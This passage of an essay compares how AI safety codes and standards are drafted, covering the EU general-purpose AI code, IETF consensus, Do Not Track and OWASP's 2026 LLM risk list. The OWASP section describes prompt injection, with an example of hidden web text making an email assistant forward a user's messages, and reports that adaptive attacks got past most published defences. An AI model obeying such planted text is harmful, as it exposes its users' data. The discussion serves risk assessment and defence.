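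Civil society groups complained mainly about access. The Commission itself announced four rounds of workshops for providers, scheduled between October 2024 and March 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that civil society groups got one dedicated workshop, after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Access to the minutes is a more serious matter. In December 2024, the European Commission promised to share the minutes of the providers' workshops with all plenary participants. Unnamed sources told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had not done so by April 2025. The group had received no reply from the Commission when it published. If the sources are right, the Commission broke a promise it could easily have kept.

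The two sides also describe the working group meetings differently. The Commission said participants could give spoken feedback and question the chairs. Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said there was no chat and people could only react with emojis. Both accounts may be accurate, because participants could apply in advance for a speaking slot. Some application deadlines fell before the document under discussion was available. Participants could also submit questions beforehand and vote for each other's, and the AI Office usually took the ten most popular. Academics dominated the plenary, so this method didn't obviously favour companies, but it made it hard for anyone to respond to what a chair had just said.

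Some contributors' comments went through consultants before reaching the pen-holders. The Commission hired Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) to support the drafting, and insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments. Wavestone had won an award as a Microsoft partner, and CEPS counted Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management quoted in the report, cautioned that such ties don't automatically amount to a conflict of interest. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory nevertheless planned to complain to the European Ombudsman. The Commission could have avoided much of the suspicion by publishing the summaries so that contributors could correct any that misrepresented them.

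The process was least transparent at the end, when 102 days passed between the deadline for comments on the third draft and the final text without another public draft. Near the end of that period, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. Once the text was finished, a group of members of the European Parliament complained that late changes had weakened public transparency and risk assessment. They wrote that most providers had "reportedly" received the full final draft, although the Parliament had not been consulted on the changes. The report about providers may be wrong, but a convener could prevent such disputes by sending everyone the last draft on the same day.

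The chairs said in the first draft that they wanted the process to be as transparent and accessible as possible. When the final text appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the responsible Commission vice-president, said it was "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". Her statement addressed companies' worries about the burden better than the concerns of people who felt shut out.

Providers' influence probably came mostly from being able to refuse to sign. A code that no major developer had signed would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that this gave the drafters a reason to concede just enough to get the companies' signatures. Advocacy groups could only threaten to leave, and equal speaking time would not have changed that imbalance. Reporters Without Borders did leave, while others stayed because they feared the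 code would be even weaker without them.

### Who signed and how regulators use the code

The day after publication, Google, Meta and OpenAI were undecided about signing the code, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players*. *AI Act*, a guide by the law firm UGGC Avocats, reports that Meta refused on 18 July 2025. Meta objected that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, approved the code in August. Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions an overreach.

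Given that record, it is hard to argue that the final code was unworkable. But companies may have signed without agreeing with all of it, since the Commission had offered signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty, and had announced closer checks on companies that stayed out. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, thought providers had won "important concessions" and therefore had no excuse to ignore the code.

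The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Two days earlier, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. This account is useful to regulators, but a company writing about its own compliance has a strong incentive to choose the examples that make it look best.

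The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. One set covered safety, security, independent outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. That article dates the requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August.

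Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, infers from the requests that the AI Office expects companies to have signed the code or to comply with its three chapters in another way. If he is right, a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it does something equivalent. The code would be voluntary mainly in name, and how well it is drafted would matter even to companies that rejected it. The requests are based on the Act, and a request for information doesn't mean the company has broken a rule.

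Regulators are still working out what parts of the text mean. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published on 28 October, interprets Commitment 8, which covers who in a company is responsible for systemic risk. In the first draft, the chairs asked companies to give responsibility and resources to their executives and boards. The final version requires companies to allocate four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work.

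The report interprets these terms by their ordinary meaning, the surrounding text and related law, and their purpose, then turns them into a checklist. A company deciding whether one employee can hold two of the responsibilities would also benefit from knowing why the chairs separated them. Pen-holders can write down such reasons while drafting much more easily than someone else can reconstruct them fifteen months later.

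### Measuring influence on a text

Both sides in the EU dispute cited changes they disliked as evidence of the other's influence. A better test would cover every request each side made, including those the drafters refused.

Researchers tried to trace how online contributions influenced the outcome of NETmundial, a meeting on internet governance that Brazil hosted in São Paulo in April 2014. People from many countries submitted proposals through the meeting's website, and a separate Brazilian platform collected comments in Portuguese. A committee with members from several sectors used the contributions to draft an outcome document for participants to discuss at the meeting.

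In the Oxford Internet Institute's *Crowdsourcing ideas as an emerging form of multistakeholder participation in Internet governance* (2015), Radu, Zingales and Calandro found that the committee favoured "mainstream" and "uncontroversial" contributions. A second, high-level committee commented on the first draft, but online participants could not debate its proposals. The researchers were troubled that an unelected committee could disregard a contribution without giving a reason, and recommended clear rules for assessing contributions.

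They compared NETmundial with a panel on participation at ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet domain names. The panel collected ideas only in English and heard from too few people to give the public a significant role in ICANN's reform. NETmundial was much better at attracting contributions, but its drafters still had complete discretion over what to do with them.

A preference for uncontroversial comments isn't always a fault. A committee that needs broad agreement in a short time will naturally start with proposals that nobody opposes. But it makes a simple count of accepted comments misleading, because the committee may have planned to write the uncontroversial parts anyway. An invented example shows the problem. Suppose companies request 40 changes and charities request 60, and the pen-holder accepts every request that nobody opposes:

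| Group | All requests accepted | Contested requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 20 of 40 (50%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Charities | 24 of 60 (40%) | 14 of 50 (28%) |

Companies seem to have more influence when all requests are counted, because a larger share of their requests were harmless corrections. The charities did better on the requests that someone opposed. Even this comparison treats all requests as equally important, although changing one "shall" to "should" can matter more than adding ten definitions. A researcher could ask people from both sides to rate the importance of each request before they learn which ones succeeded.

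If a pen-holder keeps dated copies of the working draft, a researcher can see whether a change came before or after the request for it, which helps to separate influence from coincidence. The recorded reasons for a change are even more informative if they include the argument that persuaded the drafters. However, a pen-holder who was swayed by a threat to walk out may not record that.

Private lobbying is harder to trace than official comments. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Google and Microsoft submitted their papers on discrimination to EU member states. A researcher who had studied only the official comments would have missed those papers. A useful record therefore also has to include meetings and papers from outside the comment process, and it should cover governments that pass on a company's argument as their own.

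Corporate Europe Observatory has strong evidence of what companies asked for and of several requests that succeeded. It doesn't give a full count of the requests that failed or of what other groups obtained. The public record supports the conclusion that providers had better access and won important changes, but how much of the final text they changed is unknown.

### When a company holds the pen

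Independent experts drafted the EU's code, which they would not have to follow themselves. Microsoft AI, the part of Microsoft that develops the company's own models, drafted its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* itself. It asked the public to comment on the draft and will decide what to change. The code will then guide how the company trains its models.

Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct for its AI models on 14 September 2026 and opened it for comment for six weeks (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It had already consulted academics and business partners and held focus groups with members of the public. Its current models had not been trained on the code, and it planned to use a revised version from 2027 (Help Net Security, *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models*).

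Under the draft, a model should give priority to the code, then to the policies of the organisation running the model, and then to the user's requests. Neither the organisation nor the user can override the code's absolute limits, which include bans on helping with mass-casualty weapons and child sexual abuse. Models must also accept attempts to correct them or shut them down, and must not hide their actions from human auditors.

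A company has advantages in drafting such a document. Its engineers can train a model on a proposed rule, see whether the model follows it, and rewrite the rule if it doesn't. An outside drafter would need access to the company's systems to do that. The company can also work quickly, because it doesn't need its competitors to agree.

Microsoft also asked some good questions. One, quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, was "Where is the language too loose to evaluate?" A reader can answer this by pointing to a sentence and describing two models that behave differently but both seem to comply with it. Another question was how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping the necessary safety constraints. Someone who thinks progress should slow down would have to reject the premise of this question before answering it.

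The EU's chairs needed companies to sign, which gave the companies bargaining power. Because Microsoft doesn't need anyone's signature, commenters can only persuade or embarrass it, which makes a public account of their comments more important. OpenAI gave a partial account of this kind after its own consultation in 2025.

The six weeks after publication ended on 26 October 2026. Microsoft promised a revision by the end of the year, and as of early December it doesn't appear to have published one or a response to the comments. When the new version appears, readers can compare it with the September draft to see what changed. They won't be able to tell which requested changes Microsoft decided not to make unless it also publishes the comments and its reasons for rejecting them.

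## Reaching a decision by consensus or by vote

Microsoft can decide for itself when its code of conduct is finished, but drafters from competing organisations need a rule for settling disagreements. They can vote, or they can let someone judge whether the group has reached consensus. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has used the second method for decades, and its participants have explained it in unusual detail.

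### How the IETF decides

Bradner (1996), in *The Internet Standards Process*, lays down the formal procedure, parts of which the IETF has since revised. In outline, it works like this:

1. Anyone can post a draft. A working group discusses it at open meetings and on a public mailing list.
2. When the group's chair thinks it has reached rough consensus, the chair issues a "last call", a final chance for the group to object.
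3. The draft goes to a steering group of about twenty experienced participants, who announce a second last call to the whole IETF. This lasts at least two weeks, or four if the draft didn't come from a working group, and anyone may comment.
4. The steering group decides whether to approve the draft.
5. Anyone who thinks the working group ignored their views or made a serious technical mistake can take the matter to the chair, then to the director responsible for that area, the steering group and finally the Internet Architecture Board. They have two months to start an appeal.

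The IETF would find it hard to vote even if it wanted to. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014) points out that the IETF has participants instead of members, so nobody could say who was entitled to vote.

At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. The hum shows roughly which way the room leans without producing a number that people might mistake for a result. The chair uses it to decide where to start the discussion. If format A gets more support than format B, for example, the chair can ask A's opponents what is wrong with it. Some evenly split groups have tossed a coin to decide which proposal to discuss first, but objections could still defeat the proposal that won the toss.

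If a chair asks whether everyone is happy with option A, everyone who slightly prefers option B will object. Resnick recommends asking instead whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. He also warns against trades in which two people each drop their objection to the other's proposal, because the group then adopts two flawed proposals.

Working software provides a check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Under Bradner's rules, a specification could advance beyond the entry level only after at least two teams had independently written programs from it and those programs worked together. The group had to remove any optional feature that had not passed this test. If two teams interpret an ambiguous sentence differently, their programs may fail to communicate, which shows the group that the sentence needs clarifying.

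The IETF doesn't apply this test to its own best-practice documents, which it calls Best Current Practices. Bradner explains that a practice generally makes sense only if people adopt it fully and immediately, so the process ends once the steering group approves the text. He also says these documents need particular care because the community agrees on them more quickly. A safety code is more like a Best Current Practice than a protocol, but its drafters could still use part of the test by asking two companies to apply a clause separately and comparing what they did.

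The procedure also requires public minutes, mailing-list archives and copies of all written contributions. Even so, the book chapter *Internal governance of the IETF, W3C and IEEE* describes decision-making in such bodies as complex and often opaque. A newcomer can read thousands of messages and still not know which objections the chair considers serious.

### Why five people can stop a hundred

Suppose a working group wants AI developers to keep full records of chatbot conversations for five years, so that investigators can reconstruct accidents. A hundred participants support the draft. Five object that the records will contain passwords and medical details, which the draft doesn't require anyone to protect. Nobody answers their objection. In a vote, the draft would pass with 95% support. Under rough consensus as Resnick describes it, the draft can't go forward, because the group has ignored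 a sound objection.

This doesn't give the five a veto. The group could answer their objection by adding a rule on encryption or showing that another clause already covers the problem. If the chair judges that the group has considered and answered the objection, the chair can declare rough consensus even if the five are still unhappy.

If each of the 105 participants independently has a 5% chance of noticing the privacy problem, about five will notice it, and the chance that at least one does is 99.5%. The chance that most of them do is practically zero, so a majority would not vote to address the problem unless the five who noticed it first persuaded about fifty others.

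The same reasoning can favour a small group of supporters. Resnick imagines an expert who loses a technical argument and recruits a hundred colleagues, some from sales and marketing, to write in on his side. If the chair asks each of them for new information and nobody replies, the chair may declare rough consensus against the hundred. Resnick calls this the most controversial part of his account and concedes that an appeal would be very hard to judge.

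Some participants thought Resnick was changing the rules. *Review of: draft-resnick-on-consensus-05* (2013) objected that his draft offered "fundamental enhancements" to IETF practice instead of clarifying it. The review cited older guidelines, under which the group's dominant view should generally prevail. Resnick acknowledged the difference in the final version, and the IETF published his memo for information only. Chairs probably both weigh objections and count heads.

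The method is easier to apply when participants agree on what the text is for. An IETF chair can compare an objection with the group's charter or a list of technical requirements. If the drafters of a safety code disagree about whether developers should bear a cost at all, the chair may have no such standard, and ruling that an objection has been answered would then be a political decision.

### How commercial interests slow agreement

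Answering every serious objection takes time, and people with money at stake have a reason to keep objecting. In *Standard Setting Committees*, Simcoe (2012) measured how much this slowed the IETF as the internet became commercial. A June 2010 manuscript of the study gives the details.

He collected 3,521 drafts that IETF working groups received between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial interest with what he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the share of organisations on a group's mailing list with .com or .net addresses. Across the IETF, the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to over 80% by 2001.

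Companies might be attracted to difficult subjects that take longer anyway, so simply comparing groups would be misleading. Simcoe therefore used informational and experimental IETF documents as a control. These often come from the same working groups as standards and go through the same publication steps, but the IETF doesn't endorse them as standards, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If commercial interest causes delay, it should slow standards more than these documents.

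It did. In the main comparison, which covers 773 standards and 393 other documents, each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time standards took relative to the other documents. The estimate varies with the method:

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point | Extra days for a 30-point rise |
|---|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 | 234 |
| Standards and other documents with similar characteristics | 6.8 | 204 |
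| Similar documents from the same working group | 5.4 | 162 |
| Corrected for documents that may have changed type during drafting | 12.3 | 369 |

Simcoe concludes that commercialisation added about eight months to a process that took an average of 774 days for a standard. In the main comparison, standards became about 4.5 days slower for each point of commercial participation, while the other documents became about 3.3 days faster. Standards therefore took about 135 days longer after a 30-point rise. The other 99 days in Simcoe's estimate are time that standards would have saved if they had sped up as the other documents did.

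He attributes the delays to two conditions. A company gains when a committee chooses its technology, and it has trouble compensating the losers. Some delay is useful because proposals improve while people argue, but together these conditions make the argument last too long. The delays were greatest for applications and the transport of data, where technology was changing fastest. The gap between standards and other documents was also about five months wider for academic and non-profit authors, perhaps because they had less to offer in a bargain. This last result is less certain because the difference fell to three months and lost statistical significance when he compared documents from the same working group.

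Both conditions probably apply strongly to AI safety. Other parties can't easily compensate a developer for a rule that delays its next model, and competition law restricts payments between rivals. Most internet companies lost something by waiting, because they needed a common standard for their products to connect, whereas an AI developer that dislikes a safety rule may prefer no rule at all. Eight months may therefore be an underestimate for a safety code written by consensus, although this is an inference from the theory.

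The EU's code for general-purpose AI took just over nine months from the first plenary to the final text, even though the companies had large interests in it. But its appointed drafters didn't need the participants' consensus.

### Do Not Track

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, had a much longer delay with Do Not Track. Under the proposal, a browser would send the signal "DNT: 1" with each request for a page, and websites would then stop tracking that user. In September 2011, W3C set up a working group to define the signal and decide what websites had to do when they received it.

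The group included browser makers, advertising companies, academics and privacy advocates. Many advertisers thought the signal should stop them from using someone's browsing history to choose advertisements, but not from collecting data for purposes such as measuring audiences. Privacy advocates wanted to limit the collection itself. By their definition, a company that kept someone's history but showed them a generic advertisement was still tracking them.

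When discussion failed to settle a point, the chairs asked for competing texts and written objections to each, then chose the text with the weakest objections. Like the IETF's method, this relied on the reasons people gave rather than how many people were on each side. In July 2013, the chairs rejected an advertising industry proposal as the basis for the rules on compliance and explained their decision in writing.

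The group could reach decisions this way, but it couldn't make members accept them. Jonathan Mayer, a privacy researcher at Stanford, left that month because he saw no viable path to consensus. The Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade body, left in September, saying that the group could not produce a workable solution. The version that went to last call in April 2014, after two and a half years of work, did define tracking, as collecting data about a person's activity across different contexts and keeping, using or sharing it outside the context it came from.

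Advertising companies could keep collecting data during the talks, even from people who had switched the signal on. They could also argue against legislation by telling Congress that the industry was already working on a solution. They therefore had less reason to hurry than the privacy advocates did.

The advertisers also had a reasonable complaint. In February 2012, they promised to respect a choice made by users. A few months later, Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the Do Not Track signal by default. Advertisers replied that a default setting didn't show what a user wanted. An editor of the W3C specification wrote a change to the widely used Apache web server that made it ignore the signal from that browser.

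W3C closed the Do Not Track group in January 2019 and published its documents as notes instead of standards, because too few companies had adopted them. A later signal, Global Privacy Control, did better in California, where the law requires many businesses to honour it. In 2022, the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case with the state's attorney general, partly over its failure to honour the signal. This suggests that Do Not Track failed more because companies faced no penalty for ignoring it than because it was poorly defined.

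### The Open Source AI Definition

Voting can settle a question faster, but the losing side may then dispute the vote. This happened when the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, wrote a definition of open-source AI. Open-source software comes with its source code, so people can study and change it. For an AI system, the closest equivalent to source code might be the trained model's parameters (the numbers it learned), the training software, the training data, or all three.

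In early 2024, about 30 volunteers worked in four groups, each examining one system: Llama 2, BLOOM, Pythia or OpenCV. They voted on which components someone would need to use, study, modify and share the system. The organisers combined the votes and classified each component by comparing its total with the average. Parameters and training code were classified as required, while training data fell into a middle category of components that might be required.

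OSI's final definition, published on 28 October 2024, requires developers to release the parameters and the code, and to describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must also say where others can get any data that is publicly available or for sale, but they don't have to release all their training data.

Critics argued that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data, so the definition fails to guarantee the freedoms it is meant to guarantee. They also disputed the use of the votes, because the groups were small and included developers of the systems under review, such as Meta employees in the Llama 2 group, and because a middling result did not clearly support leaving the data out.

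OSI replied that privacy and copyright laws often prevent developers from sharing data, and that a strict rule would exclude, for example, a medical model trained on confidential patient records. It treated the votes as advice for the drafters, and its board approved the final text after further public drafts and discussion. Meta, whose Llama models don't meet the definition, also publicly disagreed with the result.

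Another problem with comparing votes to an average is that a component's score depends on what else is on the list. Suppose ten components receive 100 votes in total, and training data receives 14 of them. The average is 10, so training data scores 1.4 times the average. If the organisers then add five obscure documents and each gets one vote, the average falls to 7. Training data now scores twice the average, although nobody has changed their mind about it.

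An advisory vote is a sensible way to start a draft. But if the count is published, people who like the result will treat it as a decision. A convener can partly prevent this by announcing beforehand who may vote, how it will count the votes and who will make the final decision.

### Signals for AI crawlers

The IETF is now working on a problem that closely resembles Do Not Track. In January 2025, it set up the AI Preferences working group to make it easier for people to express how AI models should use their online content (IETF, *Progress on AI Preferences*, 2025). The group is writing a vocabulary of possible uses and a second document that explains how to attach a preference to a web page so that a crawler can read it.

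Minutes of the group's July 2025 meeting, in the IETF's *AI Preferences*, record a plan to submit the work in August and a preference for something "good enough to be shipped quickly". But a last call within the group produced no consensus. The group's history page shows that on 23 September the area director moved the deadline for the second document from August 2025 to August 2026. An AI-generated IETF session summary described the group as "back to square one". The IETF's *Session Summary* (2026) warns that such summaries may be inaccurate, but the new deadline and later minutes support this one.

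Much of the dispute is about categories. The participants discussed terms including "Foundation Model Production", "AI Output" and "Search", and whether search should count as part of AI output. If it did, a newspaper that barred AI systems from using its articles in their answers might also disappear from search results unless it made an exception. According to the same summary, the group agreed to separate search from AI output.

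Publishers may also want different rules for different companies. Two participants asked for signals that could take account of private agreements, according to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026). For example, a publisher might refuse AI training in general but license its archive to one developer.

By March 2026, the group had removed many of the contentious terms from the vocabulary. Mark Nottingham, one of the chairs, said the group made progress at its special meetings but little between them, according to the minutes (IETF, 2026). Removing disputed terms makes agreement easier, but it could leave out the distinctions that publishers most need. A signal that didn't separate search from AI answers would be of little use to a newspaper that depends on search for readers.

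The April version of the vocabulary, by Keller and Thomson (2026), carries a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". On 28 July 2026, the group's document list still showed that version as the latest. The document on attaching preferences had expired because nobody had updated it since October 2025. Both documents were due in August, so the group had about a month to settle the terms and hold another last call. It looked likely to miss a second deadline.

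As with Do Not Track, some participants have little reason to hurry, because developers can keep collecting pages in the meantime. But publishers have more power than web users had, because they can block crawlers, sell licences or sue. The EU's code for general-purpose AI also commits its signatories to respect recognised machine-readable signals from copyright holders, so a finished IETF standard might have some legal weight in Europe.

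### Settling the rules before the dispute

Groups can avoid some of these problems by agreeing on how to decide before they know who will benefit. A vote is most useful after the group has answered the objections and still has several acceptable options. For instance, experts might agree that developers should report incidents quickly but disagree on whether the deadline should be 15 or 30 days, and more discussion may never settle that. Voting also suits rankings, as OWASP's contributors have found with their list of security risks. Voting early is riskier, because people in the minority may keep a serious objection to themselves once they see how many disagree with them.

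The convener should finalise the list of voters before announcing what they will vote on. Suppose 60 participants are split 35 to 25 on a clause. If a company on the losing side registers 15 employees the day before the vote, its side wins by 40 to 35. Giving each organisation one vote and excluding anyone who joined after a set date would prevent this, although a company could still fund friendly organisations to join early.

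Even the IETF needs a list of eligible people for one purpose, choosing the committee that appoints its leaders. It draws the committee's members by lot from volunteers, who normally qualify by attending several recent meetings. An attendance rule keeps out people recruited for a single decision, but it favours those whose employers give them time to attend.

To stop repetition, a chair should be able to rule that a subject is outside the group's scope, or that the group has already answered an objection and nobody has offered new information. The chair should give the reason in writing, and participants should be able to appeal to someone who has no stake in the outcome. When an objection concerns values, as the dispute over consent did in the facial recognition talks, the chair can narrow the question but should leave the decision to the agreed voters or the convener.

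A deadline needs a consequence that the people who gain from delay would dislike. Imagine a company that earns $1 million a month from a practice the group might restrict, and spends $50,000 a month on the talks. Each month of delay is worth $950,000 to it. If an independent drafter's text takes effect on a fixed date unless the group agrees on a different text first, the company gains nothing by stalling beyond that date. This works only if the text has some force. Companies can ignore a voluntary code whoever wrote it, so the convener may need to back the text with a law, a purchasing rule or companies' advance promises.

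As a weaker safeguard, Bradner's rules for the IETF once required the steering group to review any standard that had stayed at the same level for two years without reaching full status, and to decide whether to end the work. The IETF dropped this requirement in its 2011 revision because the reviews were not happening, which suggests that a review deadline does little unless someone has a reason to enforce it.

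The EU's AI Act called for the general-purpose AI code of practice to be ready by 2 May 2025, and allowed the Commission to impose common rules if it wasn't ready by 2 August. The drafters missed the first deadline, which had no penalty, and finished on 10 July, about three weeks before the second. This is consistent with the argument that deadlines work better when missing them has consequences, but the companies also had another reason to want the code by 2 August, because their legal duties began that day.

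A default can also give the other side a reason to stall. If privacy groups expect the pen-holder's text to be stricter than anything they could negotiate, they can wait for it. One remedy is to have each side submit a complete text by the deadline and let a panel that both accepted at the start choose one without changes. An extreme text is likely to lose, so both sides have a reason to compromise beforehand. Major League Baseball settles some salary disputes this way. But a player and a club have to accept the panel's figure, whereas a company that loses can still refuse to sign a voluntary code.

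## Checking a vote against incident records

People who vote on a safety document seldom find out whether they were right. In 2026, the leaders of the OWASP list of security risks in language-model applications compared their contributors' votes with records of actual incidents. Such tests are rare in AI, but the incident records have serious faults.

### How OWASP makes its list

OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit founded in 2001 that publishes free guidance on software security. It is best known for a list of the ten most serious risks in web applications. The list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a baseline, according to Respan's *owasp llm top 10* (2026).

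Steve Wilson, a software executive, started a similar list for language-model applications in 2023. According to the first edition, nearly 500 people joined and about 125 contributed actively. They spent a month proposing threats, wrote up 43, and cut these to ten through several rounds of voting. Small teams revised each entry, and the public reviewed the result. The project has since grown, and IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack* credits it with more than 600 contributors in 18 countries. OWASP (2026) claims more than 30,000 members, but that counts people on LinkedIn, and only hundreds vote.

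Until 2026, the vote alone decided the order of OWASP's list of language model risks. For the 2021 edition of its web list, by contrast, OWASP chose eight of the ten categories using test results from real applications. It chose the other two from a survey of practitioners, which was meant to catch risks too new for the tests to find. This approach wasn't possible for language models in 2023. Wilson told ReversingLabs, a security company, that the risks were purely theoretical when the list began, and that 2026 was the first year with enough data to influence the ranking.

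### The 2026 results

The project leaders collected 7,714 incidents from a database of harms caused by AI and from public vulnerability databases, which record security flaws in software. They then built programs called classifiers to sort the records into categories, and found that 6,639 had enough detail. The vote carried 75% of the weight in the final ranking and the incidents 25%, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026).

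| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank | How the vote and the incidents compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | First in the vote, outside the top ten by incidents |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agreed |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 | Agreed |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Near the bottom of the vote, near the top by incidents |

In a prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that a model reads. An attacker might hide text in a web page to make an email assistant forward its user's messages. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Misinformation is false or misleading output that a person or another program relies on.

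Some other risks changed rank without a reported conflict between the two measures. Unbounded consumption, in which an application lets users or attackers run up huge computing costs, rose from tenth to sixth because practitioners grew more worried about it. Improper output handling, the failure to check a model's output before passing it to other software, fell from fifth to tenth. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. A ranking alone can't show whether a risk has grown or shrunk.

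### Combining the two rankings

The weights alone don't determine the order, because it also matters what they are applied to. Suppose the leaders averaged each risk's two ranks, with the lowest score finishing first. A risk that came first in the vote and twelfth by incidents would lose to one that came third and second:

First and twelfth: 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 12 = 3.75

Third and second: 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.75

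Prompt injection ranked eleventh at best by incidents, so this method would have given it a score of at least 3.5. The two measures agreed on sensitive information disclosure. Even if it ranked only third on both, it would have scored 3 and placed ahead of prompt injection. But prompt injection finished first, so a plain average of ranks can't have produced the list.

An average of scores could have done so, because scores preserve the size of a lead. Suppose voters give prompt injection 100 points and disclosure 70, and their incident counts convert to 5 and 85 points. If votes have a weight of 75% and incidents 25%, prompt injection averages 76.25 points and disclosure 73.75, so prompt injection stays first.

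Published accounts leave some doubt about how the list was ranked. ReversingLabs reports that the 75-to-25 weighting determined every final position. Invicti, which also sells security software, writes that prompt injection kept first place mainly because strong defences explain its low incident count. If the leaders adjusted the ranking for those defences, their judgement decided the top of the list. A convener who combines two measures should publish the formula and both sets of scores, so readers can check whether anyone adjusted the result.

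The leaders defended the weights by calling the list "a consensus product" that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn. If two estimates of the same quantity are unbiased and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate way to combine them is to weight each in inverse proportion to its error variance. Giving the vote 75 percent and the incident data 25 percent is then right if the incident data's error variance is three times the vote's, so that its typical error is about 1.7 times as large. Nobody seems to have measured either variance, so the split is a guess, though a cautious guess is reasonable in the first year.

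OWASP could improve the guess by checking whether the 2026 vote or the 2026 incidents better predicted the incidents of 2027. The comparison would favor the incident records if the databases miss the same kinds of incident every year, because the old and new records would then share the same gaps.

### Whether good defences explain the gap

The project leaders call the shortage of prompt injection incidents a "defense effect". They argue that companies work hard to stop these attacks, so few successful ones reach a public database. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes the list's conclusion that the public count "understates the risk".

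People had a similar argument about the millennium bug. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars repairing software that might misread the year 2000, and few serious failures followed. Supporters of the spending credited the repairs. Sceptics pointed out that countries such as Italy had spent far less and also had few failures, although those countries probably benefited from software that others had repaired. Comparing well-prepared and badly prepared places was still the right kind of test.

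For prompt injection, the equivalent test would compare companies that run similar applications but have strong or weak defences. If the leaders are right, the weakly defended companies should suffer many more successful attacks per application. Security logs should also show many blocked attempts, and if there are few, attackers may not be trying very hard. Newer attacks offer another test. Invicti describes instructions hidden in images, audio or video as a mostly undefended route, so successful attacks of that kind should be fairly common wherever applications accept such files.

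The evidence so far doesn't fit well with the explanation that incidents are rare because defences work. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks. They adapted their attacks to each defence and got past most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Wilson himself told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them.

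The leaders could reply that companies limit the damage from prompt injections instead of blocking them. A model that can read only one customer's record can't leak the whole database, even if someone fools it. The main advice in the 2026 list is to build systems this way, so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. But if most companies already did this, the advice would hardly be necessary, and excessive agency would not have ranked so high in the incident records. Many companies evidently still give models too much power, so prompt injections against them should be causing visible harm.

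Defences may still be keeping some incident counts low, but accepting that explanation without testing it is dangerous. People could take a high count as proof that a risk is serious and a low count as proof that defences are working, so no record could count against a popular fear. To avoid this, the leaders could name, before the next count, the risks they think defences are holding down and the evidence they expect to find. They would also need to explain why defences don't have the same effect on the count of sensitive information leaks, which companies also try hard to prevent.

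The vote and the incident data may disagree partly because of how voters understood the question. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote reflects what practitioners are worried about, while the incident data shows what has caused harm. A voter might rank prompt injection first because it would be the worst risk if everyone stopped defending against it. That ranking helps a company decide whether to keep its existing defences, but to decide where to spend its next dollar, the company needs to know how much risk remains with those defences in place. Averaging the two rankings would not clearly answer either question, so it would be better to print them side by side.

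### What incident counts miss

Misinformation had the widest gap between the vote and the incidents. The project leaders think voters underestimated it. Models increasingly call tools, write code and give instructions to other models, so a model can act on a wrong answer before any person sees it. The voters' profession may also have contributed, since security specialists are used to looking for attackers and most misinformation doesn't involve one.

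But misinformation is unusually easy to record. In 2023, a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The other side's lawyers could not find the cases, and the ruling is public. By contrast, a company whose AI assistant leaked emails after a prompt injection may never notice the leak, and if it does, it has good reason not to report it.

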